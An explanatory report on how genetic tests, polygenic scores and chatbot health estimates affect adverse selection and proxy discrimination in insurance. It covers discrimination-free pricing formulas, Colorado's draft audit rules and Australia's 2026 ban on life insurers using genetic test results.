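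It also matters whether customers can choose how much cover to buy. In 2003, over 90 per cent of private health insurance contracts in the United States came through a group, usually an employer's, that offered few options, and they paid only for medical costs people actually incurred. A woman who learned she carried a BRCA variant could do little to increase that cover, but she could apply for a larger life policy, and once she had it the insurer had to renew it on the agreed terms for years. A 2026 review, *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, makes the broader point that high-risk people gather wherever the price of health insurance does not reflect their risk. In Australia, Chile and Germany, that is the public system rather than the most generous private plan.

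A test result gives the customer less of an advantage if the insurer can already estimate the risk. In earlier models of breast cancer, members of Armstrong's team found that most of the information useful for pricing came from family history, which life insurers ask about. Long-term care insurers did not ask about family history in the forms Oster and colleagues saw, so people at risk of Huntington disease had a larger advantage.

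Finally, even a strong response hardly affects an insurer if almost nobody has the variant. The table gives a rough comparison. It assumes that all carriers know their status and that people with e4 become twice as likely as others to buy insurance, and it uses nursing-home entry as a stand-in for the cost of covering them.

| | Huntington disease | APOE e4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the variant | About 0.01% | About 15% |
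| How likely carriers are to buy cover, compared with others | 5 times | 2 times |
| Cost of covering a carrier, compared with others | 4.8 times | 1.26 times |
| Rise in the insurer's average cost because carriers buy more | 0.15% | 2.7% |

The weak but common variant, e4, costs the insurer about 18 times as much as the strong but rare one. The e4 figure may be too low, because Alzheimer's leads to the longest and most expensive long-term care claims.

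In these studies, good news affected people's insurance decisions less than bad news did. Adverse selection is worst when low-risk people drop their insurance while high-risk people buy more, but only six of the women in Pennsylvania reduced or cancelled their cover, and this was not linked to their test results. People who learned they did not carry the Huntington variant were about as likely to have long-term care insurance as people who had not taken the test. If low-risk people keep their policies, the cycle of rising prices and departing customers is much less likely to start.

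### The customers insurers turn away

Studies of existing customers can miss adverse selection if insurers have already refused the people most likely to cause it. Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest health insurers in the United States rejected one in seven applications from people buying their own cover. An estimated 12 to 23 per cent of 65-year-old Americans have health conditions that would stop them from buying long-term care insurance.

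In *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, Hendren (2013) argues that insurers reject these people, rather than charge them more, because applicants know more about their own risk than insurers can find out. An insurer can find out that a woman has had a stroke, but she also knows whether her children would look after her and whether she would keep up with physiotherapy. If the insurer offered a price based on the average stroke patient, mostly those who expected to need a nursing home would accept. Raising the price would leave it with even riskier customers.

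Hendren tested this with an American survey that asked people how likely they were to experience events such as entering a nursing home, then recorded what happened to them. Among people insurers would reject, these guesses helped predict the outcome even after Hendren accounted for the information an insurer could see. Hendren found no clear evidence that the guesses helped among people insurers would accept. One explanation is that healthy people have similar prospects, while people with the same diagnosis can have very different ones.

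Hendren measures the problem with an implicit tax, which is the extra amount, above the fair price for their own risk, that a person would have to pay for the insurer to cover everyone at the same or higher risk without losing money. Suppose a customer has a 10 per cent risk of a loss, and the average among everyone at least as risky is 15 per cent. In Hendren's model people pay the premium only if they have no loss, so the fair price depends on the odds of a loss. Those odds are 10 to 90 for the customer and 15 to 85 for the group. The group's odds are 59 per cent higher, so the implicit tax is 59 per cent.

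For people whom insurers would reject, Hendren estimated that private knowledge amounts to an implicit tax of 82 per cent on long-term care insurance, 66 per cent on disability insurance and 42 per cent on life insurance. Few people would pay that much extra, so insurers cannot profitably cover them at any price. Private knowledge can therefore do serious harm that does not appear in the claims of people who have insurance. This does not require genetic tests, since the stroke patient's advantage comes from knowing her own family and habits.

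### Forecasts and experience

Before Canada banned insurers from using genetic test results in 2017, experts disagreed about how much a ban would affect insurers. In 2016, Robert Howard modelled rare variants linked to six conditions for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries and predicted a high level of adverse selection. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) contrasts this with work by the actuary Angus Macdonald and colleagues, who often concluded that genetic tests were unlikely to cause much adverse selection. Canada's Privacy Commissioner also commissioned forecasts from Macdonald and the economist Michael Hoy. According to Yanes and colleagues, both expected a ban to have a negligible effect in the medium term.

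The high forecast came from the actuarial profession and the low ones from a privacy regulator. The Association of British Insurers also commissioned RAND's *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure*. The studies of what people actually bought had more neutral funders. American public research agencies supported the first APOE trial and Hendren's work, and the National Cancer Institute and several charities supported the Pennsylvania study.

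Much of the disagreement is about how many people will take tests and how much cover they will then buy. Oster and colleagues modelled a monopoly long-term care insurer. In their model, some potential customers know they are almost certain to need care. When these customers are rare, the insurer can charge everyone the same price and still make a profit. Once they make up more than about 2.5 per cent of the population, or 5 per cent under a different assumption about demand, the insurer makes more profit by raising the price so far that only they will buy. At the time of the study, they would have made up only about 0.1 per cent of the population even if everyone eligible for a relevant genetic test had taken it.

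Below this threshold, customers in the model are better off as a group if the insurer can't see their test results. Above it, everyone is at least as well off if the insurer can see the results, because low-risk people can buy insurance again and high-risk people would already be paying the full price for their risk. A ban could therefore help customers for years and then start to hurt them as testing spreads.

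Experience so far mostly supports the lower forecasts. In *The Australian moratorium on genetics and life insurance*, Tiller, Lacaze and Otlowski (2022) note that people in Britain can buy any amount of critical illness insurance without disclosing a predictive genetic test. This insurance pays a lump sum when a customer is diagnosed with an illness such as cancer. The British agreement dates from 2001, and critical illness insurance is still widespread there. Azevedo and colleagues report that these markets are growing internationally and do not currently seem to suffer from adverse selection. In *Japanese insurers' attitudes toward adverse selection and genetic discrimination*, seven of the nine insurance employees interviewed said adverse selection had not been a significant problem, even though some applicants apparently concealed their test results.

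A small number of carriers would make little difference to premiums. Suppose that, under a ban, 100 of an insurer's 200,000 customers are carriers who pay the standard price, and each costs ten times as much as an average customer. The insurer would have to raise everyone's premium by about 0.45 per cent to cover the extra cost. The rise would be larger if more carriers applied because they knew insurers couldn't use their results.

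Canada's 2017 law and Australia's 2019 moratorium are too recent to settle the argument. A woman who learned she was a carrier and bought a policy at 35 may not claim for decades, so early claims figures would look good for insurers even if the pessimists were right. The moratorium also limited how much anyone could gain from it, because customers had to disclose their results if they wanted more than A$200,000 of critical illness cover or A$4,000 a month of income protection. The Australian government funded a study of the moratorium, but its published surveys covered the experiences of patients and health practitioners and did not measure premiums or claims.

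### When everyone has a score

The rarity of harmful variants has protected insurers, but it doesn't limit the effect of polygenic scores, because everyone has a score for every common disease. Companies already sell these scores directly to the public, often for less than $150.

Azevedo and colleagues used genetic data and health records from about 450,000 UK Biobank participants to estimate what would happen to critical illness insurance if customers knew their scores and insurers couldn't use them. In their model, people buy a policy at 35 that covers them until 65. The insurer knows their ordinary risk factors, such as smoking, blood pressure and family history, and charges the same price to everyone whose risk on these factors is within 25 per cent of the average. Customers also know their scores, so some can tell that the price is low for their risk.

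The researchers then calculated Hendren's implicit tax for people who pay that price. They modelled policies that cover one disease and policies that cover six, including Alzheimer's, coronary artery disease and type 2 diabetes. They considered two cases for future scores. In the cautious case, scores capture all the genetic risk that current methods can trace to common variants. In the high case, they capture all the genetic risk estimated from twin studies.

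| What customers know | Prostate cancer only | Six diseases, men | Six diseases, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk factors only | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Today's polygenic scores as well | 60% | 31% | 27% |
| Future scores, cautious case | 87% | 54% | 46% |
| Future scores, high case | 427% | 244% | 146% |

For comparison, the estimated implicit tax was 7 to 35 per cent in the working markets that Hendren studied, and 43 to 83 per cent where insurers had stopped selling. A policy that covers six diseases could therefore probably survive today's scores, but perhaps not future ones.

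Yanes and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect little effect on insurance because polygenic scores predict disease less well than single-gene tests do, and because most people will have high scores for some diseases and low scores for others. The table partly supports them, since covering several diseases together lowers the implicit tax. But in both future cases the tax remains within or above the range where markets have failed.

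The model assumes that all customers know their scores and correctly combine them with everything else they know about their health. However, the researchers still found high levels of selection when only half of customers knew their future scores. The participants all had European ancestry, because good scores are not yet readily available for other groups. The model also estimates how much customers could gain by acting on their scores, but not how many would act. Public research agencies in the Netherlands and the United States helped pay for the work.

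Polygenic scores can predict both illness and length of life. *Genetic health risks, insurance and retirement* (2020), published by the Dutch pension research network Netspar, reports that people in the highest tenth for genetic risk had a median lifespan 4.5 years shorter than those in the lowest tenth. Such scores already predicted risk of death about as well as sex or smoking did. Life insurers can ask whether an applicant smokes, but many countries forbid them to ask for a polygenic score.

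### Estimates from a chatbot

A chatbot could spread knowledge of risk much further than genetic testing has. Only about 5 to 10 per cent of people at risk of Huntington disease take the test, partly because they fear the result, and those who do usually have counselling first. Someone can ask a chatbot about their future health on a whim. The chatbot may also give them genetic information they didn't pay for. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2010 that customers of some genetic testing companies could use free online tools to work out their APOE status from their other results, and a chatbot could make this much easier.

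*A simulation study for multifactorial genetic disorders* modelled critical illness insurance and found that the accuracy of polygenic scores had the largest effect on premiums, followed by the share of people who knew their scores. A weak estimate of risk that millions of people have may therefore affect the market less than an accurate one that fewer people have.

An accurate estimate gives customers an advantage only if it adds to what the insurer already knows. In the UK Biobank data, ordinary risk factors accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in people's risk of coronary artery disease, and today's polygenic score added only 1 percentage point. The implicit tax for a policy covering that disease was 18 per cent, well within the range seen in working markets. For prostate cancer, the score added 8 points, and the implicit tax was 60 per cent.

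A chatbot that estimates heart risk from a user's weight, smoking and parents' illnesses would mostly repeat what the insurer learns from its application form. It could add more by drawing on months of conversation about the user's drinking, sleep or forgetfulness. The user already knows these facts, just as Hendren's stroke patient knows whether her children will help, but may not realise what they mean for her health. It is far from clear that models could make these inferences well, because in the tests on teenagers' private messages they were poor at telling people apart on most measures of wellbeing.

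People might act on a chatbot's estimate even if it were poor. Participants in the APOE trials sought more cover after learning about a fairly small increase in risk, but a trained counsellor had explained the result to them. Adverse selection requires the estimates to be right on average, so if people buy insurance because of estimates that are no better than guesses, insurers gain customers of ordinary risk and lose nothing.

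Insurers would also find it harder to learn what an applicant knows. The long-term care insurers that Oster and colleagues studied typically asked for records from any family doctor the applicant had seen in the past 18 months, and these could reveal a genetic risk. A conversation with a chatbot would not appear in those records. Even if a law let insurers see every genetic test result, they would not learn what a chatbot had told an applicant.

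For now, this evidence gives developers little reason to protect insurance markets by making a model refuse people who ask about their own health. That reason would be stronger if the estimates improved, particularly for long-term care and critical illness insurance, but better estimates would also be more useful to the people asking. Compulsory cover or limits on policy size could protect the market without withholding this information from people.

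A randomised trial could show how a chatbot's estimate of people's future health affects the insurance they buy. Researchers could give some volunteers the estimate and others only general advice, then track both groups' purchases for several years. They would also need to test whether the estimates predicted illness better than the information on an insurer's application form, since people can't select against an insurer that already knows as much about their risk as they do.

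Insurers have data that would help test the forecasts about bans on using genetic data. Canadian and Australian companies could publish the premiums, size and claims of policies sold before and after the rules changed, separately for each type of insurance. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) notes that Florida restricts life, disability and long-term care insurers' use of genetic data. American federal law does not, so Florida can be compared with similar states that have no such law. If bans cause serious adverse selection, long-term care premiums should have risen faster in Florida than in those states.

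## Why banning a trait does not remove its effect

When a law forbids insurers to price by a trait, they usually leave it out of their pricing models. This may change prices much less than legislators expect. If people who carry a certain gene file more claims, then anything they do more often than other people also predicts claims, and a model built to predict claims will use it.

The result is proxy discrimination, which means treating people differently based on a variable that predicts well because it stands in for a protected trait. It used to be mostly deliberate, as when American banks and insurers used redlining to avoid Black customers after the law banned racial discrimination. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) that AI causes it without anyone intending it. They expect that if an insurer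 withholds genetic test results and family history from a model, the model will rely on data such as television viewing, spending and location instead. The insurer may never realise that these are related to genes.

In Prince and Schwarcz's main example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access to BRCA testing for African Americans. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of BRCA-related cancers, so membership predicts claims by acting as a proxy for genes. The higher price also falls mainly on Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination by race, because race is probably not the reason membership predicts claims. Under their statistical test, a variable is a proxy for a trait if it stops predicting claims once the model also includes that trait.

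*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* calls proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when a banned trait carries information that no permitted data capture more directly. The gene for Huntington disease is the clearest example of such a trait. Other cases are easier to fix. An employer who doesn't want to hire people with criminal records, but can't see the records, may use race as a crude substitute. Giving a hiring model the records removes most of the reason to use race. More data can therefore reduce this second kind of proxy discrimination while making the first kind worse.

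Proxy discrimination is not inevitable if the data contain few traces of the trait, as in the tests on teenagers' private messages. A variable that disadvantages one group more than others may also predict claims for some other reason. Prince and Schwarcz think the evidence mostly suggests that credit scores in car insurance measure how careful people are, though critics say the scores stand in for race and income. However, Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes a study that found proxy discrimination in a set of motor insurance policies. Standard pricing models would have charged young members of one ethnic minority more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

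### A harmless habit

In the population of 1,000, 100 carriers have expected claims of 10,000 each and everyone else has expected claims of 1,000. Suppose that 80 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of non-carriers share a habit that does not affect health, such as buying a certain kind of tea. Because the insurer may not use the genetic trait, it prices by the habit instead.

| Group | People | Carriers | Expected cost | Premium |
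|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the habit | 170 | 80 | 890,000 | 5,235 |
| Doesn't have it | 830 | 20 | 1,010,000 | 1,217 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 1,900,000 | 1,900 |

Carriers now pay 4,432 on average and non-carriers 1,619, although nobody recorded the trait. The gap is about 31 per cent of the 9,000 it would be if the insurer knew who the carriers were. Some people also pay for a risk they don't have. The 90 non-carriers who drink the tea pay 5,235 for cover worth 1,000, while the 20 carriers who don't drink it pay 1,217 for cover worth 10,000.

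A regulator who noticed the pattern could ban the model from using tea. But suppose two other habits have the same rates as tea among carriers and among non-carriers, and all three are independent of one another within each group. A model that uses all three charges carriers an average of 7,681. If the regulator bans one, the model can still use the other two and charge carriers an average of 6,527. Prince and Schwarcz similarly expect that banning obvious proxies would lead a model to use less obvious ones.

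A refusal to name carriers would not help either, because the insurer can ask a model to predict each applicant's claims without mentioning genes.

### Averaging the trait out

The best-known statistical remedy puts the banned trait back into the model, which seems to be the opposite of what the ban requires. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, the economists Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed it as a way to remove proxy effects while still using variables such as postcodes and credit scores, and found that it predicts better than banning those variables outright. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) developed essentially the same procedure for insurers and defined it mathematically.

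The insurer first estimates expected claims from all the data, including the protected trait. Because the trait is included, the model no longer attributes the gene's effect to the tea. The insurer then calculates what each person would pay with and without the trait, and charges that person a weighted average of the two, with the same weights for every customer.

Let x be the data the insurer may use, d the value of the protected trait, and μ(x, d) the expected claims of someone with that x and d. Σ means the sum over every possible value of d.

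- Price that ignores the trait: μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)
- Discrimination-free price: μ\*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

The formulas differ only in the weights. P(d | x) is the chance that someone with data x has the trait, and P(d) is the share of all customers who have it. Among tea drinkers, 80 out of 170 are carriers, or 47 per cent. Weighting 10,000 by 47 per cent and 1,000 by 53 per cent gives the premium of 5,235. That premium depends on an estimate of how likely a tea drinker is to be a carrier, even if nobody calculates it. The discrimination-free price replaces the 47 per cent with 10 per cent, the share of carriers in the whole population, so everyone pays 1,900 whether or not they drink the tea.

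The method doesn't always give everyone the same price, because it keeps each variable's own effect. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for smoking and gender. Insurers in the European Union may not use gender to set prices, and in this example an insurer that simply ignored it would charge smokers 30 per cent more than non-smokers. But 85 per cent of the smokers are women, compared with 30 per cent of the non-smokers, and women claim more often whether or not they smoke. Much of the surcharge for smoking is therefore due to gender. Averaging over gender reduces the surcharge to about 9 per cent.

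### Limits of the remedy

Many variables are partly a proxy and partly a cause. Suppose the tea itself doubles the chance of a claim for anyone who drinks it. An insurer that ignored the gene would charge tea drinkers 10,471 and everyone else 1,217, almost nine times as much, even though the tea only doubles the risk. The discrimination-free prices are 3,800 and 1,900, so tea drinkers pay twice as much.

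This is a problem for another of Prince and Schwarcz's proposals, which would let insurers use only variables with a plausible causal link to claims. Stained teeth in a photograph would pass because they suggest smoking, but a hairstyle would not. Nobody would need to know a customer's race or genes to apply this test. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a variable with a causal link can't be acting as a proxy, but the harmful tea has a causal link and also acts as a proxy. Lindholm and colleagues give the more realistic example of diabetes, which raises medical costs but is also more common in some ethnic groups. A causal test would still screen out the hairstyle and the harmless tea.

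The discrimination-free prices can also bring in the wrong amount of money. With the harmful tea, the premiums add up to 2,223,000, but expected claims are 2,790,000. The formula treats tea drinking as unrelated to the gene, but most carriers drink the tea, which puts them at especially high risk. Lindholm and colleagues propose ways to correct the total. The simplest correction here is to raise every premium by about 26 per cent, to 4,769 for tea drinkers and 2,385 for everyone else.

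Even then, carriers pay 4,292 on average and non-carriers 2,623, because carriers more often have a habit that raises risk. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks the two groups should pay the same on average. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm's group give an example where their price meets none of the three most popular definitions of fairness between groups, a result they find puzzling. Insurers and regulators have to decide which kind of fairness they want before they choose a formula. Newer work offers other formulas, including one in *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) for cases with several protected traits.

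The remedy also doesn't prevent adverse selection, since non-carriers who know they are at low risk may still leave.

Law and politics may be bigger obstacles. Prince and Schwarcz worry that measuring how strongly race predicts claims may tempt an insurer to use race deliberately. In the United States, a law requiring the method could also face a constitutional challenge for forcing companies to consider race. Regulators may lack the expertise to check insurers' calculations.

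But the insurer can't work out how much of the tea's predictive power comes from the gene without knowing which customers carry the gene. This is the main difficulty for people who want AI models to refuse. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes a later method that needs the trait for only some of the customers. In tests on synthetic data, it did much better than a conventional network trained only on the customers with complete records. But as part of its training, the network predicts the trait for the other customers, so the method avoids asking people about a sensitive trait partly by inferring it.

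### Colorado's attempt to test insurers

An audit has the same difficulty, because someone has to know or estimate which customers are Black to find out whether an insurer charges them more. Colorado has spent more than five years trying to write a rule for such audits.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly based on race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and several other traits. It covers outside data, such as credit scores, social media habits and purchases, and the algorithms that use them. Genetic traits are not on the list. Insurers will have to show that they have tested for unfair discrimination, under rules written by the state's insurance commissioner, but the act does not require them to ask customers about their race.

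The act treats the use of a proxy as unfair discrimination only if the data correlate with a protected trait, the result is disproportionately bad for that group, and the harm "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. If the trait in the tea example were ethnicity instead of a gene, an insurer could argue that 5,235 is what tea drinkers cost on average. On that reading, an accurate proxy might be lawful even if all its accuracy came from the protected trait.

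A stricter 2023 draft rule from the Colorado Division of Insurance, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would have required life insurers to estimate every applicant's race or ethnicity if they used outside data. They would have used Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines a person's first name, surname and address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, so the odds are 1:1. If a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 4:1. If the first name is also twice as common among Black people, they become 8:1, or an 89 per cent chance that the applicant is Black. As with other weak cues, the calculation is correct only if the clues are independent within each group.

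The insurer would then have compared applicants it estimated to be Black, Hispanic or Asian and Pacific Islander with those it estimated to be white, after allowing for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy. It would have had to investigate further if approval rates differed by at least 5 percentage points, or if one group's premiums were at least 5 per cent above the average, provided the difference was statistically significant.

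The next step was close to Prince and Schwarcz's test. The insurer would fit its model twice, once without estimated race and once with it, and compare each outside variable's weight in the two versions. In the example of the harmless tea, drinking it adds 4,018 to the premium when the model leaves out the trait and nothing when it includes it, so the test would catch it. But the draft treated any change in an outside variable's weight as proof of unfair discrimination. Taken literally, that rule could count a variable as discriminatory even if its weight barely changed. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) objected that adding a variable to a model often changes the weights of those already in it.

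### How errors affect an audit

The Academy also warned that BIFSG's results can depend on whether an insurer uses the 2010 or the 2020 census, and on whether it gives each person a single label or a set of probabilities. In *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the law firm Debevoise says the method introduces "a significant error rate" but gives no figure.

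Suppose an insurer has 200 Black and 800 white applicants. It turns down 16 per cent of the Black applicants and 10 per cent of the white ones, a gap of 6 percentage points. The method correctly labels 75 per cent of the Black applicants and 95 per cent of the white ones.

| Label | Applicants | Turned down | Share turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 190 | 28 | 14.7% |
| White | 810 | 84 | 10.4% |

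The measured gap is only 4.4 points, below Colorado's threshold, so the insurer would pass without further testing. Labelling errors make the measured gap smaller than the real one because they put some people from each group in the other.

This assumes the errors are unrelated to the insurer's decisions, which may not be true. BIFSG is more likely to correctly identify Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those applicants are also poorer, and the insurer turns down more of them for that reason, the audit could overstate the gap instead. Errors also weaken the comparison of the two models. If estimated race is only a rough measure of actual race, a proxy for race will keep some of its weight even after the insurer adds the estimate.

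An auditor can measure these errors by asking a sample of applicants to state their race and comparing their answers with the estimates. That would probably be cheaper than asking everyone, and it would show whether the threshold needs adjusting. This method would not help with most of the other traits in Colorado's act, because the draft covered only race and ethnicity, and names and addresses are unlikely to reveal much about disability or sexual orientation.

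Colorado has still not adopted a testing rule. The life insurers' trade association presented its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). In August 2025 the state extended to car and health insurers the requirements it had set for how life insurers manage and document their use of outside data, but Debevoise reported no update to the 2023 draft of the testing rule. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the regulator reissued guidance on 10 June 2026 under which insurers need not describe testing in their annual reports until the regulator adopts a rule. Insurers must therefore have systems for managing the risk of unfair discrimination, but the state has not told them how to measure it.

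### Separating the group from the person

Colorado's draft would have made life insurers estimate the race of thousands of people who never stated it, which a strict category rule forbids an AI model to do. Supporters of refusal can reply that an auditor needs to know only the gap in approval rates, which describes a group, and not whether a particular applicant is Black.

The draft partly reflects this distinction, since insurers would have reported percentages, average premiums and model results instead of a list of names. The act also lets the commissioner publish data in grouped or de-identified form. BIFSG still has to estimate each applicant's race before anyone can calculate the group results, but the insurer can limit who sees those estimates and what else they are used for. An outside auditor could hold the individual estimates, return only the totals and then delete the estimates,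 so that the people who set prices never see them.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) suggests using privatised traits instead. A simple way to privatise an answer is to add random errors. Suppose each of the 1,000 people knows whether they are a carrier, and a program on their phone sends the insurer the true answer with a 75 per cent chance and the opposite answer otherwise. The insurer should receive about 300 answers of "carrier", of which about 75 are true and 225 false. It would expect 250 if there were no carriers, and each carrier raises the expected number by 0.5, so it can estimate that there are about 100 carriers. But someone whose reported answer was "carrier" has only a 25 per cent chance of being one.

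The errors make the total less precise. In a population of 1,000, the estimate of 100 carriers would typically be off by about 27. With 100,000 people and 10,000 carriers, it would be off by about 270, or less than 3 per cent. The method therefore suits large insurers better than small ones. It also hides only part of the information, since a 25 per cent chance is still well above the 10 per cent average for the population.

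An AI developer could draw the same distinction when deciding what a model should refuse. If a regulator uploaded a lender's files, the model could estimate each person's ethnicity during the analysis and report only the gap between groups. Unlike a strict category rule, a rule against *reporting* individual estimates would allow this audit. The model would still have to form the estimates, and it would have to withhold results for groups so small that the results would reveal something about one person.

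Such a rule would do little to stop an insurer from estimating each applicant's race, because the insurer already has applicants' names and addresses and could run BIFSG itself, as Colorado's draft would have required. The rule would protect genetic information better, because no census lists the surnames or neighbourhoods of people with a Lynch variant. But the lack of such data also makes proxy discrimination by genes harder to detect. Prince and Schwarcz imagine two similar employers, only one of which pays for its staff's health insurance. If the employer that pays hired far fewer people who had taken genetic tests than the other did, they would suspect its hiring model of using proxies for genes. To notice the difference, someone would need to know which applicants had taken a test.

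An independent research body could collect that information from volunteers who agreed to share their genetic results, claims and purchases. It could then calculate how much of each variable's predictive power comes from genes and give insurers only the corrected prices, so insurers wouldn't learn who carries the gene. The volunteers would have to resemble the insurers' customers, though, and people who fear genetic discrimination may be the least likely to take part.

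## What the law says about inferred traits

Most laws against genetic discrimination apply only to genetic tests, so an insurer that sets prices using a proxy for a gene may not be breaking any law. Insurance laws mostly don't cover estimates made without a test, but some privacy laws do.

### Australia's ban on using genetic tests

Australia's Parliament passed its ban on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 8 October. According to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Chapter 1*, an overview of the bill, a life insurer breaks the law if it takes an assessment of someone's risk into account when deciding whether to offer them cover, or on what terms, and anyone solicited or used "protected genetic information" for that assessment. The insurer is liable even if an outside company did the underwriting or the information made no difference to the result, according to Regulation Tomorrow,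 a law firm's blog.

The law protects information about whether the applicant or a genetic relative has had a genetic test, plans to have one or has been advised to have one. It also protects the test results and information about the applicant's participation in medical research.

The main exception is for diagnosed disease. An insurer may use the name of any disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a genetic relative, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis. It may also use information about the treatment and likely course of the applicant's own disease. Insurers can therefore still ask about family history.

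This exception causes trouble where a predisposition and a disease have the same name. "Huntington disease" can mean the genetic variant, which a test may find decades before any symptoms, or the illness itself. The draft regulations of mid-2026 listed 14 predispositions partly for this reason. The Assistant Treasurer explained that the draft protects a test result showing Huntington disease but not a doctor's diagnosis based on symptoms. Likewise, it protects a test result for Lynch syndrome but not a diagnosis of the colon cancer the syndrome can cause.

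An insurer may also use a test result that the applicant volunteers, if the applicant consents in writing and its use leaves them no worse off. But the insurer must not have solicited the result, and soliciting legally includes offering an incentive. An insurer that advertised discounts for good results would probably be soliciting them, which partly answers Tiller's worry about such discounts.

However, soliciting is not an offence by itself. Tiller pointed out in October 2025 that an insurer could tell a broker it would consider a client only after a genetic test. If it then made no decision about the client, it would not break the law. The final law lists the same decisions as the draft Tiller was criticising.

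The maximum criminal fine for breaking the ban is 60 penalty units, and the maximum civil penalty is 5,000 units. *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026) puts the top penalty at A$1.65 million, or A$330 per unit, so the maximum criminal fine is A$19,800. According to the Senate committee's overview, companies can face a larger civil penalty than individuals. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission enforces the ban, and a separate body hears customers' complaints.

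Applicants no longer have to tell a life insurer about protected information, and an insurer can't refuse a claim because they didn't disclose it. Unlike the industry's 2019 moratorium, the law applies to any amount of cover. *Chapter 2*, the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's review of the evidence it received, reports that financial advisers objected to having no limit because people with worrying results can now buy as much cover as they like.

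### Blood tests and shopping records

The law's definition of genetic testing covers much more than DNA tests. The Actuaries Institute's *The use of genetic testing results in life insurance* quotes the definition, which includes analysing proteins, biomarkers or metabolites to infer someone's genes or predict their risk of disease. A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as blood cholesterol level.

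The law already covers some inferences. If a company used a model to estimate someone's risk of dementia from proteins in their blood, the analysis would seem to count as a genetic test, even though nobody had examined the person's genes.

Life insurers think the definition goes too far. The Council of Australian Life Insurers' *Consultation* (2026), a letter to the Treasury, repeats the industry's request to delete the clause on biomarkers, arguing that "most of the human body and its functions are products of gene expression". Doctors routinely use cholesterol and blood-sugar tests to judge the risk of heart disease and diabetes, and insurers use the results in underwriting. Read literally, the clause could classify both kinds of test as genetic.

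The insurers have a point, since Parliament can hardly have meant to stop them from using a cholesterol reading. But their complaint shows how far the clause might reach. Poplin and colleagues predicted heart attacks from photographs of the back of the eye. If the pattern of blood vessels in the eye is a biomarker, an insurer that used such a prediction could be breaking the law. A court could instead decide that the clause covers only laboratory tests.

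No plausible reading of the law covers a prediction from shopping records or emails, because these are not products of gene expression. The table shows how the law applies to an applicant who has a Lynch variant but has never had cancer.

| What the insurer uses | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Her positive test result | Yes |
| Her doctor's advice to have a test | Yes |
| Her sister's test result | Yes |
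| Her sister's bowel cancer | No, because it is a diagnosed disease |
| A prediction of her cancer risk from proteins in her blood | Probably, under the clause on biomarkers |
| Her yearly colonoscopies | Not clearly |
| A prediction of her cancer risk from her purchases | No |

### Preventive care as a substitute for a test

The Australian Human Rights Commission had asked for the ban to cover inferences from medical care such as these colonoscopies. Its page *Genetic discrimination in life insurance underwriting* lists the lack of protection for inferred information first among its concerns with the bill. Parliament passed the law without adding this protection.

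The law arguably covers some of these inferences anyway. Suppose an underwriter sees the colonoscopies and concludes that the applicant has probably tested positive for a Lynch variant. That conclusion is about whether she has had a genetic test and what it showed, so it could count as protected information. But if the underwriter concludes only that people who have yearly colonoscopies get more bowel cancer, they don't seem to have used any protected information. Either conclusion might lead to the same premium. Tiller proposed a clause stating that genetic information remains protected even when it is inferred, which would have settled the first case but perhaps not the second.

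In its June 2026 letter, the Council of Australian Life Insurers argues that the ban should not stop insurers from using ordinary information about screening, treatment or family history, even if it relates to a condition that may be partly genetic. The Australian Treasury's draft *Insurance Contracts Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance) Regulations 2026* do not contradict this position. They protect information about *testing* for each of the 14 predispositions and don't mention inference.

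Riskinfo's *Fear of Genetic Testing May Persist Under Draft Ban* (2025) reports that Nicole Bendeich, a Sydney insurance adviser, thinks the fear of genetic testing could return "by proxy" because applicants must still disclose intensive screening and preventive treatment. People often have these because of a genetic risk. She gives the example of a healthy 40-year-old client with a family history of breast cancer. The insurer refused to cover the client for the disease despite a favourable genetic test and consistently clear screening.

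The client's family history, which insurers can still use under the ban, could alone explain the exclusion, so this example doesn't show that insurers penalise people for being screened. But it shows that a good test result may not help an applicant whose relatives have been ill. Bendeich's general point is still sound, because people who hear of such cases may not know which fact led to the exclusion.

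The law could also restrict models that don't use genetic test results as an input. Clyde & Co's *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises insurers to remove any direct or indirect reliance on genetic test results, including from automated tools. Suppose an insurer trained a model on past decisions in which its underwriters had charged more to people who tested positive for Lynch syndrome. Many of those people would also have had yearly colonoscopies, so the model might learn to charge more for colonoscopies even after the insurer deleted the test results. An insurer that followed Clyde & Co's advice would have to retrain the model on claims or on newer decisions.

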